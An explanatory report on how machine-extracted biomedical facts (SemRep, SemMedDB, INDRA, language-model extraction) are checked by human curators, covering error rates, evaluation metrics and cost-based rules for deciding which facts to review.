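# Human review of medical knowledge extracted from the literature by machine

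## From a sentence in a paper to an entry in a medical database

Biomedical text mining uses software to find factual statements in medical and biological papers and store them in a form that computers can search and combine. A stored statement, or *extracted fact*, usually has a subject, a relation and an object, as in "aspirin treats headache". Specialists call this three-part form a triple. A *knowledge base* is a database of such statements, ideally with a pointer from each to its supporting text. A *knowledge graph* holds the same material as a network in which drugs, genes and diseases are points and the relations are links between them.

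Software gets some of these facts wrong, so people check them. Some of these people are *curators*, trained specialists who read papers and decide what enters a knowledge base. Others are clinicians, students or crowd workers. This report calls all of them *reviewers*. The route a fact takes from a paper to the database determines what a reviewer can check and when.

### One sentence about malaria

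The abstract of *Chloroquine and Hydroxychloroquine in the Treatment of Malaria* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2020) begins by saying that the two drugs "have been commonly used for the treatment and prevention of malaria", and for autoimmune diseases. *Drug Repurposing for COVID-19 via Knowledge Graph Completion* (Zhang, Hristovski and colleagues, 2020) uses the malaria part of that sentence to illustrate the output of SemRep, a program from the US National Library of Medicine. SemRep works mainly by hand-written rules, which makes its steps easy to follow. *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep* (Kilicoglu, Rosemblat and colleagues, 2020) describes those steps in detail.

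**Selecting papers.** Somebody first has to choose what the software will process. The National Library of Medicine chose broad coverage. It runs SemRep on the titles and abstracts in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and puts the results in a public database called SemMedDB. The August 2020 release held more than 107 million relations from 31 million PubMed records. SemMedDB leaves out anything reported only in the body of a paper.

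**Recognising names.** SemRep splits the abstract into sentences and handles them one at a time. It pairs a bracketed abbreviation with the phrase in front of it, so "HCQ" counts as another name for hydroxychloroquine. It then picks out the noun phrases and looks each one up in the Metathesaurus of the Unified Medical Language System, a very large medical dictionary.

**Normalization** looks up each name and returns an identifier, which allows facts from different papers to be linked to the same point in a graph. Authors don't name things consistently. *Integrating AI-powered text mining from PubTator into the manual curation workflow* (Wiegers, Davis and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven name variants for a single gene, the aryl hydrocarbon receptor, including "AHR1A" and "aromatic hydrocarbon receptor". One name can also refer to two things. In the Metathesaurus, "influenza" is a synonym for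 both the disease and the vaccine against it. SemRep's developers block the vaccine reading with a rule. They also keep a list of 706 other problem cases, including the ordinary word "best", which would otherwise be read as an eye disease.

SemRep extracts relations using 1,366 rules that link a word or phrase to one of 25 relations. For example, the noun "treatment" indicates TREATS. The program looks for a subject and an object in permitted positions around that trigger word, then checks the pair against a list of allowed combinations, such as a drug that treats a disease. Here "and" joins two drugs, which belong to the same broad class, so the relation applies to both. Finally, the program checks for negation. A sentence saying that aspirin failed to treat headache would yield a separate relation, NEG_TREATS.

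Zhang and colleagues give these two triples for the malaria sentence:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Chloroquine | TREATS | Malaria |
| Hydroxychloroquine | TREATS | Malaria |

Newer systems use a large language model for much of this work. In *AI-powered Immune Cell Knowledge Graph (ICKG) with granular immune contexts* (January 2026), for instance, the researchers prompted the open model Llama 3.1 to judge from an abstract whether one item in a pair activates the other, inhibits it or has no association with it. The prompt took the place of rules like those SemRep's developers wrote.

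Many papers mention that chloroquine treats malaria, but a graph needs only one link for it, so duplicate statements have to be merged. Bachman, Gyori and Sorger (2023), in *Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale from text mining*, describe INDRA, a system that does this. They ran six text-mining programs over 567,507 articles relevant to human proteins and added statements from existing databases, for a total of about 6.7 million raw statements. INDRA assembled these into roughly 900,000 unique statements and kept the supporting sentences attached.

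Exact repeats are easier to combine than reports that describe the same reaction in different detail. One paper may report only that MEK attaches a phosphate group to ERK, using the names of two protein families, while another names the particular MEK protein, the particular ERK protein and the exact site. INDRA has to treat the second report as a more detailed version of the first. Human curation produces the same problem. Pathway Commons, which pools 22 curated databases, contains at least eight versions of this reaction.

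In the loading step, the fact enters the database along with its *provenance*, the record of where it came from. SemMedDB links each relation to its source article and to the sentence it was extracted from, called the *evidence passage*. A reviewer who doubts that hydroxychloroquine treats malaria can open that sentence and check it.

Users often filter the data they download. Zhang and colleagues started with SemMedDB and added about half a million relations from coronavirus papers. They removed generic concepts and relation types of no use for finding drugs, which left 20 million relations, then kept only the more specific ones, about 2.56 million. They wanted to remove statements like "operative surgical procedures TREATS woman", which is grammatical but contains almost no information.

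### Curated knowledge bases and software-filled graphs

SemMedDB and the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database both use text mining, but software alone fills SemMedDB's graph, while a person has to accept each fact before it enters the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database, which covers the effects of chemicals on human health. Its curators, who hold PhDs, go through 19 toxicology journals cover to cover. They also search PubMed for chemicals on a priority list and take the papers that software ranks highest. The project has since adopted PubTator, a text-mining tool that highlights and normalizes names and suggests terms to the curators. According to Wiegers and colleagues, a curator still reads the paper and enters the relation.

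Poux, Arighi and colleagues (2017), in *On expert curation and scalability*, describe two sections of UniProt, the central database of proteins: Swiss-Prot, which experts have reviewed, and TrEMBL, which is unreviewed. TrEMBL's records come from automatic annotation of protein sequences, not from text mining like SemMedDB's graph, but the "unreviewed" label gives users the same warning.

The most important biological databases still seem to have people check AI-extracted data before it is added. In January 2026, Wood, Jeffryes and colleagues wrote in *Empowering biological knowledgebases* that they knew of no resource on either of two official lists of core databases that had taken in such data without human oversight. Several of those resources were then testing AI agents for a first pass.

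The two kinds also have rather different users. Laboratory scientists use curated knowledge bases to plan experiments and interpret results. In a survey of 623 users of PomBase, the knowledge base for fission yeast, over 92% said that its absence would have a severe to extreme impact on their projects. Developers of AI systems train and test their systems against curated facts. An error in one curated entry can also spread to many others. Wood and colleagues report that 1.2 million experimentally supported entries in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do, are the basis for over a billion further entries inferred for other genes.

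People use software-filled graphs when they want breadth and can tolerate noise, above all to generate hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. *DrugReX* (2025) and *A knowledge graph–driven literature-based discovery framework for drug repurposing in aplastic anaemia* (November 2026) both describe drug-repurposing systems built on SemMedDB. The second still uses version 43, the same version number that Zhang and colleagues used in 2020. Kilicoglu and colleagues report that SemMedDB has also supported clinical decision making and medical diagnosis, where an error could matter more than in a list of ideas for the laboratory.

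### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

*Precision* is the share of extracted facts that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the texts' facts that the software found. Suppose a program extracts 100 facts from a set of papers that contain 160. If reviewers find 80 of the extracted facts correct, precision is 80% and recall is 50%.

- Precision = 80 / 100 = 0.80
- Recall = 80 / 160 = 0.50
- F1 = 2 × (0.80 × 0.50) / (0.80 + 0.50) ≈ 0.62

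F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, chosen because it is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would be. A program that extracted one of the 160 facts and nothing else would have perfect precision but almost no recall. The ordinary average would be about 0.50, while F1 would be about 0.01.

The malaria sentence shows how precision and recall can differ. Counting each drug separately, Lei and colleagues stated six facts in it, since both drugs treat malaria, prevent malaria and treat autoimmune diseases. A program that returned only the two triples in the table would have a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.33. Recall also takes more work to measure, because somebody has to read the texts and write down everything the software should have found.

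The annotators whose work Zhang and colleagues used marked triples as correct or incorrect by comparing them with their source sentences. If a sentence was false but the software extracted its claim accurately, the triple counts as correct.

Reviewers disagree with each other too, and the usual measure of their agreement is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Say two reviewers judge the same 100 facts, each accepts 80, and they give the same verdict on 90. If each had accepted 80% of the facts at random, both would have accepted a fact 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 of the time and both would have rejected it 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 of the time, so chance agreement is 0.68.

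- Kappa = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22 / 0.32 ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance matters most when nearly everything in a batch is acceptable. If each reviewer accepts 95 of the 100 facts and the two still agree on 90, chance agreement rises to 0.905 and kappa falls slightly below zero, because they never rejected the same fact.

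Kappa values vary with the material. For 6,000 annotated triples from an earlier study, Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.80. They then had four people annotate 492 new triples with relation types that the earlier set lacked, and agreement dropped to 0.41 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two reviewers. An error rate based on judgements like the second set deserves less trust.

### Where people check, and why they don't check everything

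People can review the process at three points. They can check the choice of papers, as UniProt's curators do when they evaluate 50,000 to 70,000 papers a year to curate 8,000 to 10,000. They can also check each fact before entry. The Gene Ontology's guidelines require a trained curator to verify every AI-derived link between a gene and a function against the paper's experimental evidence. Finally, they can check samples after entry. Bachman and colleagues checked samples of INDRA's statements by hand to measure how often each text-mining program erred, then used the results to estimate the reliability of unchecked statements.

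Checking every fact before entry is the most thorough of these and needs the most people. Wood and colleagues estimate that the world has about 100 to 200 full-time professional curators of such knowledge bases, but this estimate is less certain than it looks. The source they cite, *A roadmap for the functional annotation of protein families* (de Crécy-lagard, Amorin de Hegedus and colleagues, 2022), gives fewer than 100 full-time equivalents and credits the figure to a personal communication from Valerie Wood. That figure includes only people who extract gene-specific functional information into about 40 public databases. As a rough cross-check, the *Conference report* on the Biocuration 2021 meeting gives the International Society for Biocuration 232 members, some of whom may do other work. The total seems to be in the hundreds and is unlikely to be in the thousands.

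By comparison, Wood and colleagues count some 37 million research articles in Europe PMC, a free index of the life-science literature. Infra Finder's *Europe PMC* entry, updated in October 2026, gives higher figures of more than 48 million abstracts and 12 million full-text articles. The difference is partly due to what is counted, since EMBL-EBI's *What is Europe PMC?* includes patents, theses and a large agricultural collection.

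Most of this literature contains nothing for a curator to enter. Poux and colleagues drew 500 PubMed articles at random and found that 452 were outside UniProt's scope. Nineteen had relevant information, and only ten, or 2%, would have added enough to justify full curation. Wood and colleagues extrapolate that perhaps 3–6% of articles are curatable across all knowledge bases. They put this at two to three million papers, although 3–6% of 37 million is closer to one or two million. Ten papers in a sample of 500 are too few to support either figure well.

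Poux and colleagues conclude that expert curation can keep up with the literature, and their figures support this for new papers. They tracked five UniProt curators for six months, who found 814 new papers to curate, or about 325 per curator per year. At that rate, 150 curators would handle about 49,000 papers a year. About a million papers were published annually at the time, so if 3–6% were curatable, there would be 30,000 to 60,000 to curate each year. This estimate excludes any backlog and depends on curators skipping the other 94–97% of papers.

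Software that processes every abstract produces far more relations than curators can readily check. If 150 curators each worked 1,600 hours a year and spent one minute on each relation, they would need about seven and a half years to review the 107 million relations in SemMedDB's 2020 release, with no time left for anything published since.

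## How often automated extraction is wrong, and in what ways

Nobody will check all of SemMedDB's relations, so its error rate matters. SemRep, the program that filled the database, got one in ten extracted facts wrong in one 2020 test and almost one in two wrong in another. Newer systems built on large language models can recover far more of what a text contains, but about three in ten of the facts they extracted from new papers in a 2026 test were wrong.

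### SemRep's scores in different tests

In 2020, Kilicoglu and colleagues evaluated SemRep on 500 sentences from 308 PubMed abstracts, in which annotators had marked 1,371 relations. They first counted an extraction as correct only if both names and the relation matched the annotation exactly. Precision was 0.55 and recall 0.34, which means SemRep extracted roughly 850 relations, about 470 of them correct.

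Some of the mismatches weren't SemRep's mistakes. The Metathesaurus contains concepts so close in meaning that either would do, and strict grading penalised SemRep for picking one when the annotators had picked the other. The annotators had also overlooked some relations and mislabelled others. When the developers allowed for both problems, around 120 relations were regraded from wrong to right, and precision rose to 0.69 and recall to 0.42. The relaxed figures are probably closer to what a user would find on opening the evidence passages, although SemRep's own developers decided which mismatches to excuse.

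In a second test, SemRep had to find chemicals that cause diseases, using 500 abstracts from a text-mining competition called BioCreative V. Precision was 0.90, but recall was only 0.24.

Precision was high partly because the task was narrow. Only causal relations between a chemical and a disease counted, and the developers accepted six relation types as a match, from CAUSES to the much looser ASSOCIATED_WITH. They also counted an extraction as false only if both of its names matched names that the annotators had marked. If SemRep labeled an ordinary word as a disease, the error would normally not be counted, but in the first test it would have lowered the score.

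Recall was low because the competition's annotators worked from whole abstracts, while SemRep processes one sentence at a time. In 320 of the 1,066 relationships, the chemical and the disease never appear in the same sentence. Excluding those relationships raises recall to 0.35. Many of the remaining relationships are implicit. For example, an abstract may report that a patient took a drug and then fell ill, without stating that the drug was the cause.

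Scores also depend on the type of relation being extracted. In earlier tests, SemRep's precision ranged from 0.59 for interactions between substances to 0.96 for comparative statements. *Identifying Novel Drug Indications through Automated Reasoning* (Tari, Vo and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar gap within one pattern-based system. Its precision was 93.6% for links between genes and diseases but 52.6% for one protein's effect on another. The second figure comes from only 38 extracted facts, so the true precision could be quite different.

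The National Library of Medicine stopped maintaining SemMedDB on 31 December 2024, according to its *SemMedDB Database Download* page. The final version covers PubMed up to 8 May 2024 and holds 130,480,195 relations from 37,233,341 records. If the relaxed precision of 0.69 held throughout, about 40 million of those relations would be wrong. This estimate rests on only 500 sentences, but the true number is very likely in the tens of millions.

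People still use the file. NCATS Translator's *SemMedDB Minimal Reference Ingest Guide (RIG)* describes how Translator, a US government-funded platform that pools biomedical data, imports a filtered part of it. The Library no longer issues updates, so users have to do any cleaning up themselves.

### Common types of error

Software that links a name to the wrong identifier produces a fact about the wrong thing. APC is the official symbol of a gene involved in bowel cancer, but authors also use the letters for studies, organisations and processes. Mallory, Zhang and colleagues (2015) extracted gene interactions from over 100,000 articles in *Large-scale extraction of gene interactions from full-text literature using DeepDive*, and found that acronyms like this were among the main causes of error. In a random sample of their results, precision was 62%, and would have been 66% without the acronym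 errors.

Recognizing and normalizing names was SemRep's largest single source of error, accounting for 26.9% of errors. That figure covers missed facts as well as false ones, so the share of SemMedDB's false facts that have a wrong identifier may differ. By default, SemRep uses the 2006 edition of the Metathesaurus because later editions contain more ambiguous names, so a newer drug may have no entry to match.

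A program can also recognise every name but attach the relation to the wrong one. Tari and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the "induction of apoptosis" (a type of cell death) in a form of leukaemia by blocking two pathways at once, one of them named after the protein Bcl-2. The system connected "induction" with Bcl-2 instead of apoptosis, and returned a link between the leukaemia and an excess of Bcl-2.

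Mistakes in choosing the participants in a relationship accounted for 14% of SemRep's errors. The program only partially analyzes a sentence's grammar and relies heavily on the types of things involved, which helps little when a sentence contains two drugs. In Tari and colleagues' test on proteins, all 18 false positives had at least one wrong participant.

Sometimes a program identifies both participants correctly but reverses their roles. One abstract contains the phrase "inhibition of PPARgamma activity by TNF-alpha". TNF-alpha is the inhibitor but is named second, so a program that took the first name as the subject would return the reverse. Tari and colleagues' system extracted this relationship correctly. A reversed fact could lead a drug developer to the wrong protein.

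When a system misses a negation, it extracts a claim that the text denies. A paper on Hodgkin disease reported increased activity of the gene CCR7 "in classical but not in lymphocyte-predominant" disease, but the system linked the gene to the lymphocyte-predominant form. Missed negation caused seven of the 14 false positives in this gene-disease test, which is a small sample. SemRep has a list of 354 negating phrases, such as "no evidence", but applies them only within a window of two concepts, so it can miss a negation further away.

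Authors often hedge their claims, but a plain triple cannot record the hedge. In another of Tari and colleagues' examples, researchers wrote that inactivation of a protein called Rb "may be associated with" the development of small cell carcinoma, and the system stored the association without the "may". Tari and colleagues list it among their extracted relationships without indicating that they considered it an error. NCATS Translator addresses part of this problem by using the relation "treats or applied or studied to treat" in its SemMedDB import, rather than plain "treats".

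Automated extraction can record results from animals as facts about people. SemRep's index of gene names contains only human genes, so if researchers study the enzyme OGT in mice, the program may give it the identifier of the human gene. The resulting triple won't show that the gene studied was a mouse gene.

A background statement can also be mistaken for a result. Lei and colleagues introduced their subject by writing that chloroquine is commonly used against malaria, but they were not reporting a trial. The triple is true, but anyone who counts supporting papers would credit theirs with evidence it doesn't contain. In Mallory and colleagues' sample, one interaction appeared only in the title of a cited reference, and they still counted it as one the system should have extracted.

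### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly test language models on *relation extraction*, in which software decides whether a text asserts a particular relation between two things. Creangă, Marchitan and Dinu (2025) tested OpenAI's o1 on links between genetic variants and traits or diseases in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Biomedical Relation Extraction*. They gave the model both names and a few worked examples, and asked it whether the text reported a link, reported the absence of a link, or left the matter open.

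Ming, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR-RE*, tested GPT-5 on an adapted version of SemRep's test collection, first with a plain prompt and then with a fuller system they built. The system gave the model similar solved examples and database entries, then ran a second pass to reject answers that fitted known patterns of error.

| Study | System and material | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
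| Kilicoglu and colleagues | SemRep, test collection, strict grading | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Ming and colleagues | GPT-5, adapted test collection, plain prompt | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Ming and colleagues | GPT-5, adapted test collection, full system | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Ming and colleagues | GPT-5, abstracts from 2026, full system | 0.69 | unknown |
| Creangă and colleagues | o1, variants and traits, single sentences | 0.89 | 0.89 |
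| Creangă and colleagues | o1, variants and traits, whole abstracts | 0.82 | 0.82 |

On SemRep's material, GPT-5's recall is more than double SemRep's, but its precision is almost the same. The comparison favours GPT-5, which was given the names and, on average, only three possible relations per pair, whereas SemRep had to find the names itself. Some of the gain in recall must come from that help. It is more surprising that precision didn't improve. Gaps in the answer key may be partly responsible, because a model that finds a true relation the annotators overlooked is marked wrong.

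Of these figures, the 69% is the closest to the precision of a real database. Ming and colleagues took 100 articles published in 2026, too late for GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, to have seen them in training. They used PubTator to find the names, and the system reported a relation for 824 of 3,890 candidate pairs. Halil Kilicoglu, one of SemRep's developers, judged a random 500 of these and accepted 69%. He was the only grader, so we can't tell how far another expert would have agreed. Newer models may well do better, but an error rate of 31% is far above the near-zero rates that Wood and colleagues report curated knowledge bases aim for.

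The o1 scores look much better, but they are averages over all three answers, including "no link", so they don't measure the precision of the reported links alone.

Smaller open models perform worse. *Few-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (Mraz, Curk and Zupan, 2026) tested Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5 on 400 abstracts from BioREDirect, an extension of the widely used BioRED benchmark. The best F1 score was 0.44. PubMedBERT, a much smaller model trained on annotated examples from the same benchmark, had scored 0.56.

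The clearest improvement is that language models miss fewer facts. Trigger words caused 12.5% of SemRep's errors, mostly because SemRep had no rule for the author's wording, and language models don't need such rules. They are also better at extracting facts spread over several sentences. On the variant abstracts, o1 had an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.645 for the best earlier specialised model.

Negation has probably become less of a problem too, since o1 could hardly have scored 0.89 on single sentences if it often confused "linked" with "not linked". But a specialised model had already scored 0.88 on those sentences, so language models account for little of the improvement.

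Names are still difficult to extract accurately. *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing* (Hou, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 picked names out of text with an F1 of 0.89 for chemicals and 0.69 for diseases, while specialised systems reached 0.95 and 0.91. The model had to return exactly the same words as the annotators, so an answer of "asthma" for "severe asthma" would count as wrong, though many databases could use it.

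Models are also poor at judging how strong a claim is. When Creangă and colleagues asked models to rate claims as weak, moderate or strong, o1 had an F1 score of 0.38. Further training on examples raised Gemini 2.0 Pro's score to 0.60. A database can therefore still record a tentative association as a firm one.

Over-interpretation has become a more prominent error. Mraz and colleagues told their models to extract only explicitly stated relations, but the models often turned a vague association into a specific mechanism, such as one gene increasing the activity of another. Almost half of the benchmark's relations have the general label ASSOCIATION. On these, Gemma-4's F1 was between 0.20 and 0.29, compared with 0.54 for PubMedBERT.

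The models also skipped intermediate steps. If protein A activates B and B activates C, a model may report that A activates C. This happened more often when the researchers asked about one pair at a time than when they asked for every relation in an abstract at once. Asking about one pair at a time found more relations but also produced more false ones.

Ming and colleagues saw GPT-5 infer relations from little more than shared context. For example, it returned an association between DNA and cancer from a sentence that read, in part, that detecting circulating DNA "has been investigated for identifying various forms of cancer". The sentence was only about the investigation of a test.

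Language models can also add facts from memory, which SemRep could not do. When a sentence mentions a drug and a disease without relating them, the model may supply a relation it learned in training. The relation may be true, but a reviewer who opens the evidence passage will find no support for it. Precision and recall don't distinguish these cases from ordinary misreadings, so the scores above don't show how common they are.

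### Why a benchmark score is not a database's error rate

Most benchmarks come with the names already marked, but a database builder has to find them. Suppose software identifies each name correctly 90% of the time and, given the right names, chooses the right relation between them 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets both names and the relation right in about 65% of cases (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80).

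Real systems can avoid some of this loss by ignoring doubtful names. Ming and colleagues measured higher precision on the 2026 abstracts, where PubTator found the names, than on the benchmark. They suggest this is because PubTator finds fewer names but gets more of them right. The switch from a fixed answer key to a human judge may also have raised precision.

The share of unrelated pairs can matter even more. An abstract with five names contains 10 possible pairs, and one with 20 names contains 190, most of which have no relation. Take a program that reports the correct relation for 85% of related pairs and a false one for 10% of unrelated pairs. For every 100 pairs:

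- If 50 are related, it returns 42.5 correct facts and 5 false ones, so precision is 0.89.
- If 10 are related, it returns 8.5 correct facts and 9 false ones, so precision is 0.49.

Results on ChemProt, a benchmark of relations between chemicals and proteins, suggest that a program can score much higher when the test leaves out unrelated pairs. Ming and colleagues left them out, so GPT-5 only had to choose among five kinds of relation, and it scored 0.92. Hou and colleagues allowed "none" as an answer, and GPT-5 scored 0.62. Both figures are *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the separate relation types. The two teams used different prompts, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.30.

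Including unrelated pairs can also inflate a system's score if a correct "no relation" earns a point. Ming and colleagues counted such answers in a benchmark of drug interactions, where 83% of the pairs had no interaction. A program that always answered "no relation" would score about 0.83. GPT-5 with a plain prompt scored 0.77, and the full system scored 0.88. A knowledge graph stores only the positive answers, so its users gain nothing from correct "no relation" answers.

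Text length also affects accuracy. The o1 scores fell by seven points between sentences and abstracts, and full papers may be harder still. *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) compared abstracts with full text in computing papers and reported a best F1 of 0.74 on abstracts and 0.70 on full text. The drop may be different in medicine. A benchmark of single sentences can't measure this drop, because the model never has to connect a result with a drug named three paragraphs earlier.

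A database may also contain a different mix of relations from the benchmark. Based on Tari and colleagues' figures, a database split evenly between gene-disease links and protein interactions would have a precision of 73%. If nine in ten of its facts were protein interactions, precision would fall to 57%, even though the software was no worse at either task.

Benchmarks have errors of their own, and people disagree about what should count as correct. One BioREDirect abstract reports that the RNA molecule SNHG15 "was found to bind to miR-18a", another RNA molecule. The annotators chose the general label ASSOCIATION, so a model that answers "bind" loses a point. Ming and colleagues describe a similar case as a mistake by GPT-5, whose answer was that the protein PML-RARalpha disrupts transcription, the copying of genes into RNA. That answer looks defensible, because the sentence contains the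 phrase "PML-RARalpha-mediated inhibition of RA-dependent transcription".

Grading choices had a particularly large effect in the DeepDive study. Mallory and colleagues compared their results with the Database of Interacting Proteins, whose curators had recorded 226 interactions from 71 of the articles. Precision was 48% and recall 11%. The researchers then read the supposed false positives and found that 38% were genuine interactions missing from the database. Counting these as correct raised precision to about 68% (0.48 + 0.38 × 0.52). Not all of them were oversights by the curators, because the database covers only physical contact between proteins, while DeepDive also looked for proteins that switch genes on or off.

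When the researchers also accepted indirect interactions, precision reached 76%. Recall rose to 49%, but mainly because they had stopped counting interactions the system could not have found, such as those where the two gene symbols never appeared in the same sentence.

The researchers also checked a random sample of 264 extracted facts that DeepDive had estimated were at least 90% likely to be correct. They found 62% correct when the evidence passage itself had to support a direct interaction, and 83% correct when they also allowed indirect interactions and support from anywhere in the article. The stricter figure matters to a curator who wants to cite the passage as evidence, while someone drawing a rough map of which genes influence each other might reasonably use the looser one.

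Finally, merging duplicates can raise the error rate. Suppose software extracts 1,000 facts, of which 800 are correct. Many papers report the same well-known facts, so the 800 might merge into 200 links in a knowledge graph. Wrong extractions are often one-offs, so the other 200 might still form 150 links, with a few repeats from systematic errors such as the confusion over APC. Although 20% of the extractions were wrong, 43% of the links (150 of 350) would be wrong.

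## Deciding which extracted facts a person must check

Zhang and colleagues' filtered graph of drug and coronavirus research held about 2.5 million relations. At three minutes per relation, one person would need 125,000 hours to check them all, or 70 to 80 years at 1,600 to 1,800 working hours a year. A team of 75 could finish in about a year, but that would be around half of the world's professional curators of such databases.

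A database builder who can't check every fact can choose which ones a person reviews in several ways. One is to use a *confidence score*, which estimates how likely a fact is to be correct, and have people check only the facts above or below some threshold. Another is to choose by how much an error would matter, so that a person checks every claim about drug safety, for example, whatever its score. The builder can also have people check a random sample, which gives an estimate of the batch's error rate but leaves nearly all of its errors uncorrected.

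Whether to check facts above or below the threshold depends on what happens to the unchecked ones. A curated database leaves them out, so its curators do best to start with the highest scores, where they will reject the fewest facts. Bachman and colleagues estimated how this would work for BioGRID, a curated database of protein interactions. Their INDRA system had assembled about 101,000 interactions that BioGRID lacked. They expected about six in seven of the 2,200 interactions with a score above 0.9 to be correct, compared with 67% of those scoring between 0.8 and 0.9 and 29% of those between 0.4 and 0.5. If each check took three minutes, a curator would spend about three and a half minutes per accepted interaction for scores above 0.9 and more than ten for scores between 0.4 and 0.5.

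A curator who went no lower than a score of 0.9 would miss most of the correct interactions. Bachman and colleagues expected another 18,700 correct interactions among the 41,600 with scores between 0.4 and 0.9, ten times as many as among those above 0.9.

When software adds facts to a graph before anyone has checked them, reviewers will find more errors among the lower-scoring facts, because the highest-scoring ones are mostly right.

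### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule is to check a fact when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the cost of the error, exceeds the cost of checking. The numbers in the table below are all invented and assume that a check costs $2, or three minutes of a reviewer's time at $40 an hour.

| Invented fact | Chance of error | Cost of an error | Expected loss | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
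| Gene link used only in a statistical summary | 30% | $1 | $0.30 | No |
| Drug-disease link on a laboratory's list of ideas | 30% | $50 | $15 | Yes |
| Familiar drug-disease link on the same list | 1% | $50 | $0.50 | No |
| Side effect shown to prescribers | 1% | $10,000 | $100 | Yes |

The side effect and the familiar drug link are equally unlikely to be wrong, but the side effect is the fact most worth checking. A builder who chose facts for review by confidence alone would send the gene link to a reviewer and accept the side effect unchecked.

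The cost of an error should be weighted by the chance that someone acts on it. If a wrong fact would do $10,000 of damage but only one such fact in a thousand is acted on, the expected cost is $10.

The rule assumes that an unchecked fact goes into the database, but the builder can also delete it. Deleting a doubtful fact costs nothing if it is wrong and loses something useful if it is right. Suppose a correct fact is worth $5 to users, a wrong one costs them $20, and a check still costs $2:

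- Accept the fact unchecked if the chance of error is below 10% (2 / 20).
- Delete it if the chance that it is right is below 40% (2 / 5), which means a chance of error above 60%.
- Check everything in between.

This also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they caught only 80%, a check would be worth less, and the lower limit would rise from 10% to 12.5%.

In practice, expert checks cost more than $2 each, at least for harder tasks. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, researchers paid senior Rwandan doctors about $9.17 for rating each answer to a clinical question. Rating an answer takes more thought than comparing a triple with a sentence, but at that price 2.5 million checks would cost about $23 million.

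Applying the rule requires an estimate of each fact's chance of error. A confidence score can provide this only if it is *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the facts scored 0.9 are correct. If a score ranks facts well but is badly calibrated, a curator can still use it to choose which facts to check first, but not to decide when to stop checking.

### Scores learned from human verdicts

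One way to get a score is to train software on facts that people have already judged. Rodriguez-Esteban, Iossifov and Rzhetsky (2006), in *Imitating Manual Curation of Text-Mined Facts in Biomedicine*, did this with 98,679 judgments. Four evaluators had marked about 45,000 statements about molecular interactions as correct or incorrect, with each statement shown beside its source sentence. The statements came from a program called GeneWays, whose raw output was about 65% correct.

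The researchers described each fact by 68 features, including the length of the sentence, the number of commas and whether each name appeared in a gene dictionary. The most informative features came from the evaluators' verdicts, such as how often they had accepted other facts with the same verb. GeneWays was over 90% accurate on some verbs and much worse on others, so a verb's record helped predict whether a fact was correct. The researchers dropped words that might signal a negation or a hypothesis because they were uninformative.

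Given one correct and one incorrect fact, their best classifier scored the correct one higher almost 95% of the time. They could also set the threshold to suit the purpose. At one setting, 95% of the facts above it were correct, and these included 77.9% of all the correct facts. For 1,000 facts, of which 650 are correct, that works out roughly as follows:

- Above the threshold: 533 facts, of which 506 are correct and 27 wrong.
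- Below the threshold: 467 facts, of which 144 are correct and 323 wrong.

The error rate of the accepted facts drops from 35% to 5% without more human work, but 144 correct facts are left out. The builder can give them up or pay people to find them among 467 extracted facts.

The classifier agreed with the majority verdict of three evaluators about 91% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from the evaluators' own average. But the researchers had left out a group of 5,271 facts on which evaluators agreed only 74% of the time, compared with 92% in most other groups. Those are probably the facts that a classifier would judge least accurately and that a builder would most want help with.

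The scores also depend on the extraction program. A language model may correctly interpret a verb that GeneWays often misread, so anyone who switches to a new extraction system needs new verdicts on its output. Zhang and colleagues trained a more modern classifier on annotated triples to filter their COVID-19 graph.

Training a classifier doesn't always take 100,000 verdicts. Two of INDRA's developers judged 6,022 supporting sentences for 1,800 statements, and Bachman and colleagues trained several classifiers on the results. Useful features included sentence length, because the programs misread long sentences more often, and the word "promoter", which often meant that a protein was binding to DNA rather than to another protein. But when the classifiers could use only the number of supporting sentences, a formula with two parameters did better than any of them.

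### Agreement among papers and programs

That formula is INDRA's *belief model*, and it rests on a distinction between two kinds of error. Random errors are one-off misreadings, so they become less important as more sentences support a fact. Systematic errors recur whenever the program meets the same name or phrase, and further sentences don't help. For a fact that one program has extracted from *n* sentences:

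Chance of error = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*ⁿ

Here *s* is the systematic error rate and *r* the random error rate. The fact is wrong if there is a systematic error or, failing that, if the program has misread all *n* sentences at random. With a random error rate of 0.3 and a systematic error rate of 0.05, the results are:

| Supporting sentences | Calculation | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3 | 33.5% |
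| 2 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.09 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.027 | 7.6% |
| 5 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00243 | 5.2% |
| 10 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.000006 | 5.0% |

The second and third sentences the program finds greatly reduce the chance of error, but sentences after the fifth barely reduce it. The chance never falls below 5%, however many sentences the program finds.

For some programs, 5% is far too optimistic. Reach, one of the six that INDRA used, got 57 of 119 statements right (48%) when they had a single supporting sentence. With eight to ten sentences, it got 69 of 96 right (72%), so more than a quarter were still wrong. RLIMS-P, which extracts only one type of reaction, got 80% of single-sentence statements right and made no errors in the 66 fully checked statements with four or more sentences. A builder therefore needs separate error rates for each program. Bachman and colleagues suggest estimating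 these from a small number of examples, some with one supporting sentence and some with many.

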